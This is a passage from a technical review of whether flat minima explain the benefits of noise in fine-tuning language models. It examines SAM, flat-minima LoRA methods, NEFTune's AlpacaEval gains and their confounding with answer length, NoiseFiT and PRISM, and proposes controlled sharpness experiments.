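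Before pruning, SAM's average gain over the eight GLUE tasks is 0.15 points. The gains on MNLI and SQuAD are about five times their standard errors and almost certainly real. The score on RTE, the smallest dataset, fell by 1.5 points, which is within the range of chance. The largest reported gains from adding noise to representations tend to be on small datasets. If those methods work by finding flat minima, SAM should also help most on small datasets, but it doesn't in these results.

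The difference is much larger after pruning, averaging 1.4 points. That makes sense, because setting weights to zero is a large disturbance, and a flat minimum tolerates disturbances. But tolerance is only part of the explanation, because Na and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their pretrained values and retrained them after each round of pruning. When they continued training without the reset, the average gain was 0.3 points. Flatness seems to be more useful for compressing a model than for making the full model more accurate.

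### Flat minima for low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A. The layer then uses W₀ + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. LoRA also has the rescaling problem, because multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves BA unchanged. Disturbing both matrices at once also adds a term, the product of the two disturbances, that doesn't correspond to a simple step in the full weights.

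*EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the disturbance in the full weight matrix and translates it into a change to B alone. The first version of the method, Flat-LoRA, computes two gradients per step, like SAM. EFlat-LoRA reuses a running average of earlier disturbances, so it needs only one. On GPT-2 Medium, which has about 355 million parameters, plain LoRA took 4.3 hours, Flat-LoRA 9.1 and EFlat-LoRA 4.8.

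The theoretical support for the shortcut is weak. The theorem bounds the difference between the sharpness along the averaged perturbation and the sharpness that SAM would compute, and this bound approaches a constant as training goes on. In the same theorem, SAM's radius shrinks towards zero, and so does its sharpness. Late in training, the bound therefore allows an error larger than the sharpness being approximated.

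On eight GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-large, EFlat-LoRA averaged 89.4 and LoRA 88.4. CoLA and MRPC account for about 70% of the gain. The LoRA scores come from another group's paper, so differences in code or seeds may explain some of the gain, as with the noise methods. That other paper allows a fairer comparison because it reports scores for LoRA both with and without SAM. With only a few training examples per task, adding SAM raised the average over six tasks from 80.0 to 81.3. On RTE, the gain was 3.1 points, but the standard deviation with SAM was 4.3.

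Deng and colleagues conclude that lower sharpness is closely associated with better generalisation in LoRA. Their tables list scores, memory use and running times, but no sharpness measurements, so they are assuming that their method found flatter minima and that these caused the gains.

Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, estimated flatness in low-rank fine-tuning across more than 1,300 runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a generative model with seven billion parameters. They trained each candidate for 100 steps, perturbed its parameters and recorded the change in loss. This flatness estimate and the stability of the early training loss were the two most influential of 24 features for predicting the final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

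The runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and data, with 500 to 25,000 examples and up to 20% wrong labels. Bad data could easily make the early loss surface sharper and the final score lower, without either causing the other. In one failed run with low flatness, changing the optimizer settings and cleaning the data raised the score from 20.2% to 48.7%, but too much changed at once to isolate the effect of flatness. Flatness predicted performance well across these varied runs, but poorly or in reverse across the 50 BERT models, which differed only in seed. This suggests that flatness often reflects other differences between runs.

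### Pushing models away from flat minima

The strongest claim for flatness in recent work comes from the opposite intervention. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, rewarded models for being sharp and watched what happened to their accuracy. They used relative flatness, the rescaling-resistant measure of Petzka and colleagues, in which a high value means a sharp model. For the last layer of a classifier they compute it on each example as

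‖W‖² · (1 − Σ_k p_k²) · ‖h‖²,

where W is the last weight matrix, h the vector it receives and p the predicted probabilities. They subtracted a multiple of this quantity from the training loss.

Two small pretrained models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, were fine-tuned on SST-5, a five-label version of the film-review task. Both were trained for 300 epochs without dropout, with three random seeds.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, sharpness rewarded |
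|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | About 44% | About 38% |
| DistilGPT2 | About 45% | About 37% |

The sharp models did worse on new examples even though training accuracy reached about 100% in every case. When Han and colleagues removed the reward halfway through training, accuracy on new examples recovered to the ordinary level. They also raised the learning rate and added weight decay at that point, which may have helped.

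This is a sizeable effect, but the formula suggests another explanation. Training a model to be unsure of answers it has already learned could harm accuracy whatever the shape of the loss surface. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues capped ‖W‖ at 30 and fixed the length of h at 1. With five labels, 1 − Σ_k p_k² is at most 0.8, when all the labels are equally likely, so the measure cannot exceed 30² × 0.8 = 720. TinyBERT's value stayed above 700. In a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, the maximum was 2,250 and the measured value 2,210. If these values come from the same formula as the reward, the "sharp" models were close to the greatest uncertainty the formula can measure. Their actual predictions were somewhat more confident than this, because the reward halves the logits, which softens the probabilities.

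One of the paper's own checks also weakens the claim that low sharpness is necessary for good generalisation. When the reward on CIFAR-10 was ten times smaller, the sharpness measure stayed high but accuracy came close to its ordinary level, so a model can apparently be sharp by this measure and still generalise almost normally.

The more relevant finding for noise methods, which Han and colleagues point out, is that penalising flatness does damage but encouraging it beyond what ordinary training achieves brings little improvement. If plain fine-tuning already ends in a flat enough region, using noise to flatten the minimum further can bring little benefit.

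### An experiment that would test the explanation

None of these language-model experiments compares sharpness with and without noise added to the representations. The closest comparison is in the image results of Andriushchenko and colleagues, where some of the 56 transformers were trained with dropout and randomly skipped layers and others with neither. Normalised worst-case sharpness separated the two groups cleanly, but this separation did not match test error. Noise inside a network can evidently change its sharpness substantially without a corresponding change in generalisation.

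A direct test would fine-tune one encoder with the same seeds under four conditions: plain training, Gaussian noise in the task loss, the same noise in a consistency penalty, and SAM. As in the control runs proposed earlier, the penalty's two passes should share a dropout mask. SAM is included to check the sharpness measure, because a measure that cannot distinguish SAM from plain training is too insensitive to test the effect of noise.

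MNLI cut to a few thousand training examples would be a good task. The small training set leaves room for noise to help, and the full development set keeps sampling error low. MNLI also has three labels, which matters because logit normalisation with two labels always leaves the logits exactly 2 apart. The loss on an example can then take only two values, 0.13 when the prediction is right and 2.13 when it is wrong. Small weight changes don't affect this loss unless they flip a prediction, so the measure captures almost nothing about curvature. This rules out normalised sharpness on most GLUE tasks, which have two labels. STS-B is a regression task, so it avoids the problem of confidence.

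The four conditions should reach similar training losses. Otherwise, noise could appear to flatten the minimum only because training stopped at a different loss. The measurement should use clean training examples, with noise and dropout switched off, and record adaptive sharpness at several radii alongside test error. With 25 seeds per condition, average-case sharpness at one radius would take about as much compute as six full fine-tuning runs on MNLI.

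Comparing runs with the same seed, with and without noise, would show whether noise lowers sharpness. If it does, and if lower sharpness explains the benefit of noise, flatter runs should have lower error within each condition, and noise should have little further benefit among runs of equal sharpness. If noise lowers error without changing sharpness, the improvement must come from something else, such as a smoother function of the representation.

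## Noise in the instruction tuning of generative models

Chat models begin as generative models, which predict the next token of a text. Instruction tuning fine-tunes them on pairs of an instruction and a good answer. The loss is usually the cross-entropy of each token in the answer, so each answer is a series of classifications over the vocabulary. Noise on the embeddings works the same way as in an encoder, but many benchmarks score free text instead of a label, so the length of an answer can affect its score.

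### How NEFTune adds noise

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, brought random embedding noise to instruction tuning. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Convert the L tokens of a training example into embeddings with d entries each.
2. For each of the L × d entries, draw a random number between −1 and 1.
3. Multiply these numbers by α/√(Ld) and add them to the embeddings.
4. Update the weights on the ordinary task loss.

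There is no second forward pass and no consistency penalty. The noise scale α is 5, 10 or 15.

With α = 5, L = 512 and d = 4,096, √(Ld) is about 1,448, so the noise on each entry lies between −0.0035 and 0.0035, with a standard deviation of 0.0020. This range is about 345 times as wide as that of R3F's uniform noise. The noise is also not lost to rounding in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Jain and colleagues used, where neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart.

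The scaling keeps the length of the noise vector over the whole text at about α/√3, or 2.9 for α = 5. A 128-token example therefore receives twice as much noise per entry as a 512-token one. But the noise is too small to turn one word into another. In a sample of 5,200 training texts, no embedding moved closer to a different token's embedding than to its own at any α up to 15.

### Results on AlpacaEval

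Jain and colleagues tested their models mainly on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. The table shows the win rates of LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, after fine-tuning on four datasets without and with noise.

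| Training data | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79 → 64.69 | 48.26 → 62.55 | 375 → 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.34 → 79.60 | 62.55 → 67.58 | 864 → 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.74 → 76.28 | 63.48 → 64.22 | 1,011 → 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00 → 70.61 | 57.20 → 61.74 | 1,101 → 1,694 |

The 35-point gain on Alpaca is far larger than any sampling error, but it is exceptional. On the other three datasets, the gains are 8 to 9 points when GPT-4 is the judge and 1 to 5 when ChatGPT is. The model's answers are compared with those of Text-Davinci-003, which also wrote the Alpaca training answers, so a model that imitated its training data perfectly would win only about half of its comparisons, and the model had to depart from that data to reach 64.69%.

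Each result comes from one run, and Jain and colleagues chose α on AlpacaEval itself. Neither problem explains the Alpaca gain, because all three values of α raised the win rate by at least 12 points with ChatGPT as the judge. Too little training doesn't explain it either, since the win rate without noise peaked at 48.94% after five epochs, while one epoch with noise gave 55.09%. Most encoder studies control less well for training length, and longer training removed much of the apparent benefit of noise in encoders.

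Freezing the embeddings during training barely reduced the gain, leaving a win rate of 61.06%. The model was therefore not simply enlarging its embeddings to make the noise negligible, though in theory it could have. FreeLB's adversarial noise helped much less than NEFTune's random noise in a test with LLaMA-1 and Evol-Instruct. The win rate was 62.30% without noise, 63.48% with FreeLB and 67.45% with NEFTune.

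The benefit was smaller with low-rank adapters on models compressed to 4 bits, ranging from 0.1 to 10.2 points depending on the model, the data and α. The noise hardly changed scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU.

### Longer answers and the judge

NEFTune made answers longer on all four datasets, and nearly tripled their length on Alpaca. This would inflate the win rate if the judge prefers long answers for their own sake. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured how strong this preference can be by comparing concise and detailed GPT-4 answers to the AlpacaEval questions. The judge's win rate was 16.0% for the concise answers and 65.8% for the detailed ones, a wider gap than NEFTune produced on Alpaca. With human raters, the win rate rose slightly more, from 10.8% to 61.6%, so people share much of this preference.

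Jain and colleagues argue that length alone cannot explain their gains. They tried to make a plainly fine-tuned LLaMA-1 model write more:

| LLaMA-1 fine-tuned on Alpaca | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32.36 | 375 |
| Plain, forced to write at least 250 tokens | 38.58 | 1,111 |
| Plain, asked for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.01 | 621 |
| NEFTune | 61.99 | 1,058 |

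The forced answers are as long as NEFTune's but score 23 points lower. However, a model that cannot stop when it has finished will probably pad its answer, so these answers are a poor substitute for good long ones. Asking for more detail recovered just over half of NEFTune's gain, with answers only 59% as long as NEFTune's. The table does not compare NEFTune with a plain model that writes equally long answers without being forced or asked to.

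There is better evidence that win rate doesn't simply rise with length. With α = 15, the LLaMA-2 model trained on Alpaca wrote 820 characters on average and won 61.86% of the comparisons judged by ChatGPT. With Gaussian noise, it averaged 1,371 characters and won 60.93%. Beyond about 800 characters, longer answers don't seem to have raised the win rate, though both averages were at least twice the plain model's.

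Jain and colleagues also compared 140 pairs of answers themselves, with the order randomised. They preferred NEFTune in 88 cases and the plain model in 30, a win rate of 74.6% excluding draws. GPT-4's judgements gave NEFTune a win rate of 92.8%. The human result is reassuring, but the raters had invented the method and could see which answer was longer.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, got a similar result in human evaluation without adding noise. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. People preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on all 52,000 examples in 71.0% of 425 judgements, although they were told to ignore length. Much of NEFTune's advantage on Alpaca may therefore come from offsetting the effect of the dataset's short answers, which average 270 characters.

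*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), published after the NEFTune results, partly corrects for answer length by estimating the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the opponent's. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Length can still affect the corrected win rate, which moved between 23% and 29% for one model in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) when only the requested length changed. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also notes that the correction has little data to rely on when a model's answers are consistently longer than the opponent's.

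### Less copying of the training data

Jain and colleagues think noise stops the model from overfitting to the wording, format and length of the training answers. When they measured loss with the noise switched off, the Alpaca model trained with NEFTune had a clearly higher loss on the training data than the one trained without it, and a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct. Its answers to training prompts also shared fewer words and phrases with the reference answers.

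These results fit the overfitting explanation. They also help explain why the same kind of noise, Gaussian noise in the task loss, barely improved BERT's scores in the LNSR ablation. A tiny change in next-token probabilities can greatly alter a long answer. The plain Alpaca model wrote about 60 words per answer and the NEFTune model about 169. If the chance of stopping were the same after every word, it would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.6%. This shift of about one percentage point nearly triples the answer's length, but a shift of that size would rarely change the predicted label in a classification task.

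### Matched tests by another group

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, used NEFTune as a baseline for their own method, so they had no reason to favour it. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on seven small datasets with and without NEFTune's noise. The table gives NEFTune's gains. MT-Bench is a conversation test that a judge model scores out of 10.

| Training data | Examples | Mean of 18 language tasks | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1.0 |
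|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus, from Alpaca | 5,305 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 5.08 |
| AlpaGasus, from Dolly | 2,996 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| AlpaGasus, from Dolly | 9,229 | 0.45 | −0.12 | 10.07 |
| LESS, for TyDi QA | 13,533 | −0.74 | 0.11 | 3.23 |
| LESS, for MMLU | 13,533 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| LESS, for BBH | 13,533 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 3.61 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | −0.09 | 0.02 | −2.55 |

The average gain on AlpacaEval 1.0 is 3.1 points, about twice its standard error across the seven datasets. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with GPT-4's, the average gain is only 0.2 points. Even the filtered version of Alpaca gains just 5 points, against 35 for the full dataset in the original paper. Only LIMA, a hand-picked set with long answers, loses points on AlpacaEval 1.0. Its loss of 2.55 points is consistent with noise helping by lengthening short answers, but is within sampling error.

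Scores on the 18 language tasks don't depend on a judge's preference for length, and they rise by an average of 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.19. The largest of these gains is doubtful. In five of the six task categories, the plain model trained on the LESS data for BBH scores within 0.13 points of LLaMA-2 before any fine-tuning, so the table may mix up two models.

### Medical questions and named entities

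*Beyond Fine-tuning* (Christophe, Raha and colleagues, 2024) compared NEFTune with plain instruction tuning on medical multiple-choice questions. It used Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, with and without further pretraining on medical text. The scoring takes the option with the highest likelihood under the model as its answer, so no judge is involved.

| Gain in accuracy from NEFTune | MedQA | USMLE | MMLU, medical | MedMCQA |
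|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.44 | −0.66 | 2.05 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B, further pretrained | 4.33 | 0.14 | 1.17 | −1.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.33 | −2.63 | 0.47 | 1.79 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, further pretrained | 1.25 | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.05 |

Nearly all the benefit is on MedQA, where the average gain is 4.1 points. Over the other three benchmarks it is 0.1. This is strange, because MedQA and the USMLE set both contain questions from the US medical licensing exam or in its style, and NEFTune lowered the USMLE score in three of four cases. A real improvement in medical reasoning should have appeared in both. The average gain also shrinks from 2.1 points for the weakest model to 0.1 for the strongest, much as it did with stronger encoders. (The paper prints the scaling factor as √(α/(Ld)), with α inside the square root. If the code did the same, the noise was 2.2 times weaker than in the original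 method.)

Labelling the names, dates and amounts in a text is closer to the encoder tasks. Wu and Luo (2026), in *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model for this task on financial text. Noise raised F1 from 0.901 to 0.912. The test set is a tenth of 1,693 sentences and contains roughly 530 entities, so the 1.1-point gain corresponds to about six entities and is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.3 points. The noise "magnitude" was 0.1. If this is α, the noise was 50 times weaker than NEFTune's with α = 5. If it is the range for each entry, the noise was about 29 times stronger than in the 512-token example.

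*mhGPT* (2024) uses NEFTune on mental health text, but its baseline is a different model, a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the noise.

Large generative models therefore gain about as little from noise on tasks with fixed answers as well-trained encoders did. None of these studies includes a regression task like STS-B, so they provide no evidence on how noise affects predicted scores.

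### A retrieval model that gained nothing

Rashiti, Karunaratne and colleagues (2024), in *RETRO-LI*, tested NEFTune on a model that looks up related passages while predicting text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures the quality of its predictions, and lower is better. Without noise the model averaged 22.61 over three seeds. With noise on the training text, the results were:

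| α | Best run | Middle run | Worst run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.91 | 23.08 | 58.32 | 34.77 |
| 10 | 22.95 | 25.18 | 59.68 | 35.94 |
| 15 | 23.02 | 25.20 | 54.68 | 34.30 |

The averages with noise are very poor because one of the three runs in each row got stuck. The other two came close to the baseline. Noise may not have caused the failures, since Rashiti and colleagues report that some runs without noise also got stuck. With only three seeds, the baseline runs could easily all have succeeded by luck. The successful noisy runs average 23.7, so there is no sign that noise helps either.

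Adding Gaussian noise to the retrieved passages did slightly better. Over six seeds, it lowered perplexity on all seven unfamiliar text collections, but by at most about 1%, which is within the variation between seeds. Most of the model's layers started from random weights, so the experiment is only a loose test of noise in fine-tuning.

### NoiseFiT

Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, moved the noise into the hidden states and brought back the consistency penalty. Their aim was to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The method, NoiseFiT, works in four steps:

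1. Run a batch through the model with and without noise.
2. For each layer, divide the average size of the clean activations by the average change due to noise. This is the layer's signal-to-noise ratio.
3. Add Gaussian noise to a few layers, usually the three with the highest or the lowest ratio. The noise grows with the spread of the activations and with the model's uncertainty.
4. Train on 0.5 · L + 0.5 · KL(P‖Q₁) + 0.1 · KL(Q₁‖Q₂).

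Here L is the task loss on the clean pass, P is a softened version of the clean prediction, and Q₁ and Q₂ are predictions from two noisy passes.

Khadangi and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on 832 simple factual questions and tested them on 208 similar ones. Grok 3 generated the questions and judged the answers. The table gives the overall scores. Its noisy columns cover the four three-layer settings reported for each model.

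| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | NoiseFiT, average | NoiseFiT, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.4 | 28.8 | 33.2 | 36.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50.6 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 78.4 |

The best of NoiseFiT's four settings always beats plain fine-tuning, but choosing it by its score on the test questions favours NoiseFiT. Averaged over the settings and the five models, the gain is 1.9 points. With 208 questions, the standard error of a single score can reach 3.5 points. The paper's significance tests compare NoiseFiT with the model before fine-tuning, so they don't show that noise improves on plain fine-tuning.

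Results on standard benchmarks are mixed. Khadangi and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with noise in 20 settings. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, three settings beat plain fine-tuning, one tied and 16 did worse, with an average change of −0.2 points. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, 16 settings beat plain fine-tuning, and the average change was +0.4 points.

As with the encoder methods that have several components, NoiseFiT's results don't isolate the effect of the noise, because the plain baseline uses only the task loss and the comparison therefore changes both the noise and the loss. The adapters also have a dropout rate of 0.05, which may make the two noisy passes differ. A run with the full loss and no added noise would separate the effect of the noise from those of the loss and dropout.

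### Noise for more varied answers

In PRISM, Xu and colleagues use noise to make a model give different answers to the same prompt. They add noise to special-token embeddings, as described earlier, and pair each training prompt with several good answers. They also add noise when the model generates text, so a new noise sample can lead to a different answer.

They tested this on creative writing with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two judge models scored quality from 0 to 100, and diversity measures how far apart in meaning the answers to one prompt are. These are the Qwen results on story prompts:

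| Training | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| NEFTune | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| PRISM's data, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| PRISM, noise in training only | 37.7 | 45.4 |

Most of the extra diversity comes from the varied training answers. Across both models and both writing tests, PRISM's noise adds only 1.5 points of diversity but 5.6 points of quality, which is surprising for a method meant to increase diversity.

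This experiment is also a useful independent test of NEFTune because every story had a target length of 800 words. NEFTune raised quality by 1.7 to 5.0 points over plain fine-tuning in the four comparisons. Xu and colleagues also used eight mathematics and coding benchmarks, where a program can check the answer, and counted a problem as solved if any of 64 or 256 attempts was right. NEFTune beat plain fine-tuning on seven and tied on one. The two largest gains were 10 points each, both on small competition sets. On one of them, AIME 2024, 10 points is three problems out of 30. The other gains were at most 1.6 points. The improvements are modest, but a preference for long answers cannot explain the mathematics and coding results.

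*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) gets varied answers without noise in training, by appending random vectors to the prompt of an already trained model. This also raises the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) adds noise to the words of the training instructions instead of their embeddings.

### Why these results cannot settle the flat-minima question

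None of these studies measured how the loss responds to changes in the weights. The NEFTune loss measurements are not clear indirect evidence of a flat minimum either. A model at a flat minimum should have a smaller gap between its losses on training text and new text, and NEFTune did narrow this gap, but mostly by raising the training loss. A model that fitted its training data less closely would show the same pattern, whatever the curvature around its weights. The new text also came from a different dataset, a case the usual generalisation bounds do not cover.

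The higher training loss would complicate a comparison of sharpness too. One could stop the plain run when its clean training loss matches that of the finished NEFTune run, then perturb the weights of both models. Testing them on held-out Alpaca examples would show whether the flatter model, if there is one, also predicts new answers better. Win rates could not show this, because a change in answer length can move them by tens of points.
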